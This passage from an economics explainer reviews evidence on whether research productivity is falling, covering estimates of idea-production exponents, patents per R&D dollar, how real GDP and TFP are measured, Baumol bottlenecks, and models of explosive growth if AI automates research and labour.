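Measuring gains in absolute rather than percentage terms shrinks the decline in gains per researcher but does not eliminate it. Yearly absolute gains in TFP have grown somewhat since the 1930s, but research effort has risen 23-fold. TFP grew by an average of 1.5% a year and roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold decline in percentage terms becomes a decline of about 14-fold in absolute terms. Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so the decline for corn is still at least sixfold in absolute terms.

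For computer chips, measuring progress by the number of transistors added instead of by percentage growth reverses the result. The number of transistors per chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number added per researcher each year rose more than 150,000-fold. Slate Star Codex reports that Michael Webb, a co-author of the paper, defended using percentages for chips at a conference. If a new material makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension, about 5% more of them fit on a chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million. This is a good reason to measure progress in chips by percentages, but it does not necessarily apply to corn or to the economy as a whole.

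For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used absolute amounts because life expectancy has grown linearly, so their results need no conversion. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Oeppen and Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time had risen by 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the years of life saved by progress against a disease by multiplying the disease's share of all deaths, the average number of years each victim loses, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths and each victim loses ten years, a 1% fall in its death rate saves 20 years of life per 1,000 people. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, reaching more than eight, then fell to just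 over one by 2006. The early rise shows that research does not always get harder from the start.

Papers and trials are rough measures of effort, since researchers can spread the same work over more papers. Research effort on new drugs is measured by spending, which avoids this problem. Drug companies' research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, even with success measured by the number of drugs approved, and then partly recovered. The choice of unit greatly affects the size of the decline, but outside computer chips it rarely eliminates it.

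### Estimating φ and λ

These figures also give estimates of φ, the exponent that measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, then 1−φ equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For the US economy, this is 5.1% divided by 1.5%, or 3.4, so φ is −2.4. For computer chips, it is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy because chips improved much faster. Each doubling of transistors per chip raised the research needed for the same percentage growth by only about 15%, whereas a doubling of TFP would raise it more than tenfold.

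Linear growth in TFP would imply that φ is zero if research effort had been constant, but effort rose 23-fold. For TFP to triple along a straight line, the drag from existing knowledge has to offset the additional researchers' contribution, which requires φ to be about −2.9 if λ = 1. φ could be near zero only if effective research effort hardly grew or additional researchers contributed almost nothing.

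The estimate of φ for the US economy also depends on which form of TFP economists use. In the form that multiplies only labour, TFP grows about 1.5 times as fast as in Solow's form, while research productivity falls at the same rate in both. Switching from Solow's form to this one raises the estimate from −2.4 to −1.3.

A bigger problem is that λ is unknown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that if research effort and technology both grow at constant rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to 1−φ, which equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research effort. With TFP growing at 1.5% a year and effort at 4.3%, the ratio is about 0.35. Each row of the table is consistent with this ratio.

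| λ | φ | Years until TFP growth halves if research effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 23 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 93 |

The first row differs from the estimate of −2.4 because this simple method ignores the slowdown in TFP growth. Steady growth in the past cannot show which row is right, but the rows imply very different futures.

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, partly because their method already gives less weight to less able researchers. They note that research productivity would still have fallen if effective effort had grown only half as fast. With λ = 0.5, the decline in the US economy is about 8-fold in percentage terms and about 3-fold in absolute terms. Using a low λ and absolute units together therefore removes most of the decline.

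To estimate λ and φ separately, economists need data in which research effort speeds up and slows down and technology responds. Erdil and colleagues compare several statistical methods for making these estimates. Their results depend heavily on assumptions about random fluctuations, such as whether researchers working at the same time share the same good or bad luck. Often they could not even reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, meaning that research effort has no effect on progress. Research surely has some effect, so this result mainly reflects how little information the data contain.

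They also stress how uncertain the data are. Progress in chess programs, for example, could be due to the few people who work on the leading programs or to everyone who studies game-playing software, and the two groups may have grown at very different rates. Two estimates of Chinese TFP growth between 1978 and 2004 put it at 3.6% a year and near zero, mostly because they use different GDP figures. Bloom and colleagues abandoned several case studies, including one on the falling price of light, because they could not work out which research to count. The technologies they did report may therefore not be typical.

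### Whether the decline should surprise anyone

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex accepts these findings but thinks that steady progress from exponentially growing effort should have been the default expectation. The US economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and the country now has about 25 times as many researchers as it did then. If progress had kept pace with the number of researchers, he calculates, the economy would now be growing by 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018.

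He makes the same point about psychology. If its ten or so founders had ten revolutionary insights in a generation, today's hundred thousand experimental psychologists ought to have a hundred thousand. He also notes that marathon records have improved no faster as the number of marathons has grown from two to more than 800. He concludes that the easiest discoveries come first. He argues that bad universities or a shortage of geniuses could not explain a pattern that appears in so many fields and periods.

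The examples are persuasive evidence against the assumption that 25 times as many researchers should produce growth 25 times as fast. They do not show why growth should be constant instead of slowing down or speeding up a little. Jones's semi-endogenous model gives a reason, since growth in it settles at a constant rate. The examples also do not show that easy discoveries come first. If λ were very low, adding researchers would achieve little even in a field full of easy discoveries, because they would duplicate each other's work. Marathon runners are also limited by the human body, which does not limit ideas.

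At the conference, someone objected that science would stagnate once society could no longer supply more researchers. Alexander answered that people have often been wrong to expect exponential trends to end. But a trend that depends on growing effort gives no reason to expect growth to continue once the effort stops growing.

### Patents per dollar of research

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, suggests that researchers may still be having good ideas, and that research productivity may be falling because firms are slow to adopt them or regulations block them. It compares the fall to a car that uses more and more fuel without accelerating faster, which could happen because the engine is wearing out or because the car is going uphill.

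Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, the study that Marginal Revolution described. They used US Census Bureau records to match patents, their measure of ideas, to nearly all US firms from 1977 onwards. They examined the link between research and patents separately from the link between patents and growth.

Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. The ratio fell among publicly listed firms, the kind that Bloom and colleagues studied, but these firms account for a shrinking share of patents. Firms that doubled their research spending obtained about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more in the 2010s. Citations by other firms and breakthrough patents also rose relative to research spending, which suggests that firms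 were not just patenting smaller inventions, although breakthroughs peaked around the internet boom and then fell back.

Patents per dollar can rise even if φ is well below 1. If the stock of ideas tripled while each researcher's output rose by only half, φ would be about 0.4, and growth would slow if research effort stayed constant. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee faster growth in the stock of ideas.

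The stronger response of patents to spending is also weak evidence about φ. If existing knowledge made discoveries harder, it would affect every firm, so the estimated number of patents firms obtained for a given level of spending would fall from one five-year period to the next. It fell significantly in only 2 of the study's 18 versions of the estimate. But one of those two, which used ordinary patents and R&D spending, is the closest to Bloom and colleagues' approach.

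The second half of the study compared growth in firms' patents with growth in their sales per worker. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that patents did not account for increased until the early 1990s and then declined. The study therefore places the problem in the step from ideas to output. A possible reason it gives is that firms have become better at keeping their rivals from using new ideas.

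The decline in growth outside patenting is uncertain. This growth was about as high at the end of the period as at the beginning, and part of its peak around 1990 came from the Census Bureau's decision to include finance and real estate starting in 1992. It also includes any benefit that firms get from ideas they did not patent themselves. If new ideas had become less useful to firms that did not patent them, growth would appear to have fallen for reasons other than ideas.

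A firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, so a stable link between a firm's patents and its sales does not show that patents still raise the economy's productivity as much as before. If patents per dollar rose by half while research spending tripled, firms must have obtained more than four times as many patents a year. Annual TFP gains did not quadruple, so each patent seems to have added less to the economy, even in absolute terms.

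### Rising returns and faster obsolescence

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) point out in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that US firms have greatly increased their spending on research. If research in private firms were really becoming 8–10% less productive each year, managers should have noticed and spent less on it. The paper uses Census Bureau surveys to study research and revenue in manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018.

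They first estimated how much a firm's revenue rises when its stock of past research grows by 1%, after allowing for labour, machines and materials. This effect has increased substantially since the 1970s. It is strongest among market leaders and in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, and weaker among small and young firms. They then calculated that the additional revenue from each additional dollar of accumulated research has doubled since the 1970s, whether they assume past research loses 10% or 30% of its value each year.

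A doubled return needs an explanation, because firms should expand their research until the return only just covers the cost. That cost depends on interest rates, taxes and how quickly research becomes obsolete. If the interest rate is 5% and research loses 15% of its value each year, a firm needs a return of about 20%. For the required return to double to 40% at the same interest rate, research would have to lose 35% of its value each year. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research fell during this period, so Ando and colleagues infer that obsolescence rose sharply.

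Competition between researchers could be the reason. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. In 1983 Lotus released a better program, which replaced VisiCalc as market leader. Ando and colleagues find that firms do less research when their rivals do more, and that this effect has become much stronger since 1990. In a later version of the abstract, they add that when research becomes obsolete faster, useful research accumulates more slowly and contributes less to productivity growth. On this view, researchers still find good ideas, but new ideas add less to the stock because they displace more old ones.

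Product obsolescence explains why firms would keep spending on research, but it explains slow national growth less convincingly. VisiCalc lost its commercial value, but the program that replaced it used the same idea of an electronic spreadsheet. In quality-ladder models, every innovation makes an earlier product obsolete, and productivity still grows exponentially.

Firms can also spend heavily on research while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, is falling. A 1% improvement is worth more to a firm in a larger market, so the firm may be willing to hire more researchers to achieve it. Bloom and colleagues argue that demand for better chips grew so fast that chipmakers kept increasing their research even as each doubling of chip density required more people.

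### Ideas that fail in the market

A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. It draws on an earlier version of the work by Fort and colleagues, which found that the average patent's stock market value had fallen while the number of breakthroughs per dollar had risen. The author infers that firms are making better technologies but earning less from them.

National productivity depends on each firm's productivity and its share of sales. If two firms with productivities of 2 and 1 each have half the market, average productivity is 1.5. If the less productive firm's share rises to 60%, the average falls to 1.4, although neither firm has lost any knowledge. The essay cites Decker and colleagues, who found that US firms' productivity had kept growing at the same rate while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most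 of the decline in competition to lagging firms' failure to catch up with the leaders. The cause could be market power, regulation or poor financing, and the author does not claim to know which.

Worsening markets could explain a modest slowdown such as the one since the 1970s, but the whole gap between effort and results is much harder to explain this way. TFP growth fell by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, and most of the measured decline in research productivity comes from growth not speeding up when research effort rose 23-fold. If λ is 1 and existing knowledge does not make percentage growth harder, worsening markets would have had to offset almost all of a 23-fold acceleration. If λ is 0.25, the additional research would only have doubled the growth rate, and worsening markets could plausibly have offset that.

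## How knowledge turns into measured output

Comparisons of research with economic growth usually use total factor productivity (TFP) as the outcome, and economists calculate TFP from real GDP. A new technology's contribution to real GDP depends on both how much the technology improves and how much people spend on it. Knowledge and measured output can therefore grow at very different rates, even if every firm adopts new ideas immediately.

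### How statisticians build real GDP

To add up different goods, statisticians value them at their prices. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis handbook *Estimating Methods* (2023), people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in one year. The next year they buy 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20. Fruit output grows by 20% at the first year's prices but by only 6% at the second year's. The bureau multiplies the two growth factors, 1.20 and 1.059, and takes the square root, which gives growth of 12.7%. It does this for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results together, which is called chaining.

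Until 1996, the bureau valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculates that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was extremely expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices its rapid growth dominated the total.

With chaining, each good's growth counts in proportion to its current share of spending:

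growth of real GDP ≈ sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good makes up 2% of spending and its quantity rises by 30%, it adds 0.6 percentage points to growth. Statisticians adjust quantities for quality, so a computer that is twice as good counts as two computers, to the extent that they can measure the improvement.

The weights matter most when a technology becomes so cheap that people spend less on it even as they use more. For example, an economy might produce computing and one other good, whose output never changes. Computing starts at 10% of spending, and each time its output doubles, spending on it halves relative to spending on the other good.

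| Computing output | Computing's share of spending | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.11 |

A hundredfold increase in computing raises real GDP by only 11%, or about 0.2% a year if spread over 50 years. Another hundredfold increase would add 0.1% in total. GDP would have risen by 58% if computing had kept its 10% share. Measured at the original prices, it would have risen almost elevenfold, and at the final prices by 0.1%.

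Even old, simple products can become much cheaper. Sichel's *The Price of Nails since 1700* finds that the price of nails, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by a factor of about 15 from its peak. Nails have hardly changed in form, so the fall came mainly from better ways of making them. A further fifteenfold fall would make little difference to GDP, because people now spend so little on nails.

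### Exponential GDP from a constant flow of new goods

The same method can also produce exponential growth in GDP when nothing in the economy grows exponentially. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) proves this for an economy with a constant population, in which firms introduce a constant number of new goods each year. The quantity and quality of each good may rise after its introduction, but not exponentially in the long run.

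In a simple example, a manufacturer releases one new gadget a year, sells it for $100 in its first year and $98 in its second, and then withdraws it. Each year, people spend the same fixed amount on each of the two gadgets on sale. To measure inflation, statisticians compare the prices of goods available in both years, and the only such gadget has become 2% cheaper. Since total spending is constant, they conclude that real output has risen by about 2%. This happens every year, so measured real GDP doubles in about 35 years, even though people still buy two kinds of gadget in the same quantities as before.

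In Horii's theory, the long-run growth rate of GDP equals the average rate at which goods become cheaper relative to the newest good, weighted by each good's share of spending. Growth continues if firms keep introducing goods, the goods become cheaper with age, and people eventually spend little on very old ones. If people kept spending most of their money on old goods, whose prices had nearly stopped falling, growth would fade to zero.

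Measured GDP can grow exponentially even if φ is not 1. Horii's basic model assumes φ = 0 and a constant population, so the number of goods grows linearly, as knowledge does in the usual idea production function under the same assumptions. Measured GDP still grows exponentially because consumers keep shifting their spending to new goods.

Whether people really become exponentially better off depends on what the new goods do for them. Horii asks whether someone today would agree to live 200 years ago in return for any amount of money. Anyone who would refuse, perhaps because no sum could buy modern medicine then, has gained more from new goods than GDP shows. But if each gadget replaces the last only because of fashion, people in the example are no better off after 35 years, despite their measured growth.

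### Faster technology without faster GDP growth

Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP growth is a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures is better. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people care less about having more of it and spend a growing share of their income on music. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the music.

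Anson Ho, recommending the essay, summed it up as showing that technology could accelerate "by many orders of magnitude" with little change in GDP growth. Trammell's most extreme model has an endless series of goods. Good n costs n − t at time t until it becomes free at time n. The benefit from consuming x units of a good is 1 − e^(−x), so no amount of any one good can give a person a benefit of more than 1.

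With a fixed budget of ¼, people buy only goods that will become free within one period. If i is the time left until a good becomes free, they buy −ln i units of it. The good's share of spending and its growth rate are then

share = −4i · ln i

growth = −1 / (i · ln i)

Each good's growth rate multiplied by the spending on it is always 4. A good that will be free in 0.01 periods grows about 7.5 times as fast as one that will be free in half a period, but people spend about 7.5 times less on it. Adding up all the goods gives GDP growth of 400% per period forever, although consumption of every good eventually becomes infinite. Trammell compares this to books, where anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

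In the model, the effect of faster technological progress on GDP growth depends on what goods cost before they become free. If goods become free 100 times as fast and nothing else in the price formula changes, GDP also grows 100 times as fast. For growth to stay at 400%, each good must also cost, throughout its development, a hundredth of what an original good cost the same length of time before becoming free. People then gain access to new goods 100 times as fast as in the original economy, with the same GDP growth.

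But this compares two economies that were always different. If one economy switched from the slower path to the faster one, prices would have to fall by an extra factor of 100 during the transition, and real GDP would rise by the same extra factor. A large acceleration could therefore cause a temporary surge in GDP without showing up in long-run growth rates.

Trammell uses the model to show what is possible, not to predict that GDP growth will stay near its present rate. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth will at some point exceed ten times that rate. But he suggests that a similar shift in spending helps explain why frontier growth has been so steady, citing as evidence Bessen's finding that several important categories of goods gained and then lost shares of spending as they became more abundant.

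### What total factor productivity contains

Because TFP is a residual, it includes much besides technology. When orders fall, for instance, a factory may keep its staff and machines but use them less. Its output falls while its measured inputs stay the same, so its TFP declines without any loss of knowledge. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco therefore publish a version of TFP that removes the effects of the business cycle, as Matthew Klein explains in his newsletter *The Overshoot*.

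This makes it hard to interpret short periods of fast growth. According to the San Francisco Fed's *FedViews* (2026), output per hour in US business grew by 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, 1.5% from 2005 to 2022, and 2.5% between early 2023 and mid-2026. Better technology could explain the recent increase, but so could more investment or more intensive use of existing equipment.

TFP also rises when workers move to jobs that suit them better, or when productive firms gain customers from less productive ones. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court. She graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but private employers offered her nothing better than work as a legal secretary. In 1960, 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men, and by 2010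 the share had fallen to 60%. Opening these jobs to talented people who were once kept out raises output even without new technology.

TFP also includes skills that statisticians cannot measure. Statisticians can count years of schooling, but better teaching and what people learn at work are harder to measure.

Market power also distorts TFP when economists count monopoly profits as income from capital, because they then overestimate how much capital contributes to output. If the correct exponent on capital is 0.3 but they use 0.4, and capital per worker grows by 3% a year, they will underestimate TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points. If profits rise over time, this error can look like a technological slowdown.

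The largest errors in measured output may come from new and better goods. *Cataloging Growth* (Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink, 2026) uses language models to analyse 5.1 million product listings in the catalogues of the US retailer Sears. It estimates how much buyers paid for different product features, then uses this to separate inflation from improvements in quality. By this measure, consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or 4.2% a year, compared with 10.3-fold, or 2.6% a year, by standard measures. But the index excludes services, so total consumption need not have grown so much faster than standard measures show. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports that the correction is especially large before the Second World War. If so, it would make the later slowdown in growth look sharper.

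Official statistics also miss part of the benefit of free goods such as social media. Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) estimate this benefit in *GDP-B* by offering people choices that reveal how much they value these goods. Statistics can also omit output for accounting reasons. In *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), the research group Epoch AI calculates that reported US GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points too low because the figures leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the country.

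Such errors do not necessarily explain the productivity slowdown, because earlier figures missed improvements too. Jones points out that TFP growth slowed most in manufacturing, where economists generally consider output easiest to measure. It fell there from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards, while in private business as a whole it fell from 1.1% to 0.6%. Unmeasured free services cannot easily explain the larger fall in manufacturing.

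### Research that works through better machines

Knowledge can raise output without raising TFP. Most studies find only a weak statistical link between measures of knowledge and TFP, which seems to contradict the view that research drives growth. *R&D and Growth* (Samaniego, 2007) shows that both can be true if research mainly makes capital goods cheaper and better. In the paper's model, the link is weak even when new knowledge is the main source of growth.

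Suppose the only effect of research is to make machines of a given quality 3% cheaper each year relative to consumer goods. If the exponent on capital is one third, and economists measure output in consumer goods and adjust machines for quality, output per worker eventually grows by 1.5% a year and capital per worker by 4.5%. Capital's contribution is a third of 4.5%, or 1.5%, which accounts for all the growth in output per worker. TFP therefore does not grow, even though there would be no lasting growth without the research.

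The result depends on how economists measure output and capital. Official GDP also counts the rising quantity of machines produced. If investment is a fifth of output, GDP per worker grows by 2.1% a year and TFP by 0.6%. If statisticians overlook the improvement in machines, measured capital grows by 1.5% a year and TFP by 1%. The same research can therefore appear as TFP growth of 0, 0.6% or 1% a year.

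This complicates the estimates of φ that economists derive from national TFP. If part of the benefit of research appears as capital, TFP understates what researchers achieve. If that part grows, research productivity seems to fall faster than it does. Samaniego also warns that patent-based estimates of the idea production function may be biased.

A weak link does not prove that research is important, however. In *R&D*, Comin also assumes that most innovations from research and development are built into new equipment, but he reaches a very different conclusion, that research and development adds less than 0.3–0.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. He bases this estimate on research spending, reasoning that firms enter research until its costs match its expected rewards, so the amount they spend indicates how much technology the research produces. New knowledge could still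 matter more than that, because people also find better ways of working outside of formal research.

### When slow inputs hold back fast ones

Even rapid improvement in one part of the economy may do little for total output if other parts do not keep up. The economist William Baumol described this problem in services such as live music. If manufacturing workers become twice as productive and their wages double, hairdressers' wages must also rise, or people will leave the trade. Hairdressers who cut no more hair than they used to must then charge about twice as much. If people keep getting haircuts, they spend a larger share of their income on an activity whose productivity is not growing.

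A simple production function shows how strong the effect can be. Let output be the harmonic mean of two inputs, X and Z:

Y = 2 / (1/X + 1/Z)

Both start at 1. Z stays there, while X grows by 5% a year.

| X | Output | X's share of spending | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Without limit | 2 | 0% | 0% |

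Output never exceeds 2, even if X depends on knowledge that grows exponentially. Almost all spending goes to the scarce input, Z, so further growth in X adds little to output.

The limit on output depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose Z stays at 1 and X rises to 10. If output is the geometric mean, √(XZ), it reaches 3.2 and grows half as fast as X. If the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their ordinary average, it reaches 5.5 and eventually grows almost as fast as X. The limit also disappears if Z keeps growing. In the harmonic case, if Z grows by 1% a year, output growth approaches 1%, however much faster X grows.

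People can also relieve a bottleneck by giving slow tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the productivity of capital in individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving more and more tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Some tasks still need people, however. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people have to decide which ones to invert.

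Bottlenecks may matter even more for living standards than for measured GDP. People may spend more on slow-growing services because those services have become relatively expensive, or because they want more of them as they grow richer or their tastes change. Baqaee and Burstein find that if rising incomes or changing tastes cause this shift in spending, Baumol's effect is twice as important for their preferred measure of welfare.

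### Growth without new ideas

Output can also grow for decades with little new knowledge. Charles Jones divides the 2% annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s into these parts:

| Source | Percentage points a year | Requires new ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling and skill | 0.5 | No |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No |
| More capital relative to output | 0.0 | No |
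| Better use of people and resources | 0.3 | No |
| A larger share of resources in research | 0.7 | Yes |
| A growing population, which supplies more researchers | 0.3 | Yes |

Half of the growth in this calculation comes from sources that do not need new ideas, and that half alone would double output per person in 70 years. The exact shares are uncertain. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) attributes 30% of growth from 1950 to 1993 to education, 50% to rising research intensity and 10–15% to population growth.

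The sources may also depend on each other. Students may have stayed in school longer because new technologies made education more valuable, in which case part of education's contribution came from new ideas. Capital contributes nothing in the table because it grew at the same rate as output, and Jones's method credits that growth to the improvements that made more investment worthwhile.

An economy can raise its capital relative to output by investing more. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production function, doubling the share of output invested eventually raises output per worker by 41%, with no change in technology. Most of the gain comes in the first few decades. A growing workforce can also raise total output, though not necessarily output per person.

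Existing knowledge can keep raising productivity as it spreads. Suppose a technique makes workers twice as productive, but only 10% of them use it. If that share rises to 90% over 40 years, average output per worker rises from 1.1 to 1.9 times that of a worker without the technique. That is growth of 1.4% a year without any new inventions. Much of the rapid growth in countries that were catching up with the United States came from adopting technology that already existed.

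None of these sources can sustain growth forever. Everyone who can use a technique eventually does, and the share of people in work cannot exceed 100%. Average schooling in the US labour force rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century, but it has nearly stopped rising among recent generations. As those generations replace older workers, annual growth will lose the half percentage point that rising schooling added, unless something else replaces it.

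## Growth projections when AI does the research

AI could keep adding to research effort after schooling and the share of people in research stop rising, because companies can run more AI systems whenever they can afford the chips and electricity. If those systems can do researchers' work, higher output pays for more research, and more research raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out the conditions under which this loop accelerates growth.

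### When output pays for research

In their model, output is

Y = A · K^d

where A is technology and K stands for everything that people can make more of by investing output. The exponent d measures the returns to these inputs. With d = 1, doubling K doubles output, and with d = 0.5 it raises output by 41%. Fixed shares of output go to investment and to research, and technology follows the usual idea production function with the exponents λ and φ.

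Suppose output has grown at a constant rate g for a long time. K then grows at the rate g too, and so does research effort. As in Charles Jones's semi-endogenous model, technology grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research effort. If we call this ratio r, output grows at the rate

r·g + d·g = (r + d)·g

This equals g only if r + d is exactly 1, in which case growth is exponential. If r + d is greater than 1, inputs that grow by 2% a year make output grow by more than 2%, which then makes the inputs grow faster, so growth is explosive. If r + d is less than 1, the growth rate falls towards zero.

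Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, taken from Bloom and colleagues, so d has to exceed 0.68 for output to grow faster than research and investment. If d is 0.68, 2% growth in research and investment adds 0.64 percentage points to output growth through technology and 1.36 through K, for a total of 2%. If d is 1, output grows by 2.64%.

The US data do not determine λ and φ separately, but the condition depends only on their combination, r. Estimates of φ from other data are much higher. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) cites Ang and Madsen's estimate of 0.98 for 26 countries since 1870, and Klüppel and Knott's estimates of 1.02 to 1.24. Ang and Madsen divide research effort by population to allow for the growing variety of products, so their φ cannot be used directly in this formula. But if φ were above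 1, knowledge would grow explosively even with constant research effort.

### Why replacing workers raises d

At present, people can invest in machines but not in workers, so d is the exponent on capital, about a third, and r + d is about two thirds. Sustaining exponential growth therefore requires a growing workforce as well as spending a fixed share of output on research.

If AI systems and robots could do every job, people could buy more labour just as they buy more machines. The exponents on capital and labour would then both count towards d, bringing it to about 1. Erdil and Besiroglu support this with the replication argument that duplicating every factory, including its workers, should double output.

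Land, minerals and energy could keep d below 1, because investment cannot easily expand them. With Kremer's exponent of one third for land, d would be 0.67, just below the threshold for explosive growth. With an exponent of one tenth, d would be 0.9 and growth would be explosive.

If AI did all the research but none of the other work, d would be about a third. The loop would then be too weak for explosive growth, unless AI research also became cheaper as technology improved.

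Output could also grow very fast without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy with no technological progress, in which people invest in AI workers as well as ordinary capital. Here r is 0 and d is 1, so output grows exponentially at a rate that depends on the cost of an AI worker. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, not counting robots. At that price, output grows by 30% a year if people save a fifth of it. If the brain does ten times as much computation, as some estimates suggest, growth falls to about 6%, before subtracting wear and tear. Erdil and Besiroglu call any growth above 30% a year explosive, even when the rate is constant.

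### A linear past and an explosive future

The condition also changes what a straight line in past productivity implies about the future. The table assumes that λ is 1.

| φ | r | Technology if research stays constant | Growth is explosive if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Grows as t² | 0 (and even at 0) |
| 0 | 1 | Grows linearly | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | Grows as √t | 0.5 |
| −2.1 | 0.32 | Grows as t^0.32 | 0.68 |

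When φ is 0, a constant number of researchers produces only linear growth. But r is then 1, so any positive d makes growth explosive once output funds research.

For example, suppose each researcher adds 0.0002 a year to productivity, which starts at 1 with 100 researchers. If their number never changes, productivity rises by 0.02 a year and reaches 3 after a century. If their number rises in proportion to productivity, 200 researchers add 0.04 a year when productivity is 2, so growth stays at 2% a year and productivity passes 7 after a century. If their number rises in proportion to output, productivity becomes infinite after 100 years, because output rises with productivity to the power 1.5 once capital keeps pace.

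Philippon's finding that US TFP has grown linearly therefore does not imply that it will keep doing so if AI takes over research. But the US record is less favourable to explosive growth than this example, because linear TFP growth required a large increase in research effort. With λ = 1, φ is about −2.9 and r about 0.26, so explosive growth would require d to exceed 0.74. AI could meet that condition if it replaced nearly all labour, but not if it replaced only half.

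### Tasks that resist automation

The condition treats d as constant, but d falls if AI can do only some tasks and the others remain essential. Under competition, d equals the share of spending that goes to what machines produce. That share shrinks as machines become abundant, and people spend more of their money on work that still needs people, such as haircuts in Baumol's example. Growth can therefore accelerate for a while and then slow as the tasks that need people limit output.

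Suppose AI does some tasks at practically no cost and leaves a fraction f to people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−ε))

where ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. With ε = 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises a hundredfold. This is a one-time gain, but if it took place over ten years, growth would average 58% a year.

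Under the same formula, automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth, as in a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. If people automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year and ε is 0.5, output grows by about 2% a year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but growth stays constant because the last few tasks still limit output. Jones and Tonetti point out that growth in this model can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

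Jones and Tonetti call the essential tasks weak links. They calculate that infinite productivity in all of today's software work would raise US GDP by only about 2% if ε is 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. They also calculate that if AI did half of all work, which accounts for a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20% with ε = 0.3.

These gains are smaller than Erdil and Besiroglu's partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the other tasks fixed. If the people and equipment that AI replaces could do the remaining tasks equally well, the gain in the second example would be about 78%. The gains are also sensitive to ε. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour. With ε = 0.75, GDP would more than triple even if no workers changed tasks.

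### Simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the additional output pays for more research. They assume λ is 1 and φ is −2. The results below come from their March 2026 draft, which they describe as preliminary.

| | AI continues past automation | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
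|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than workers by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
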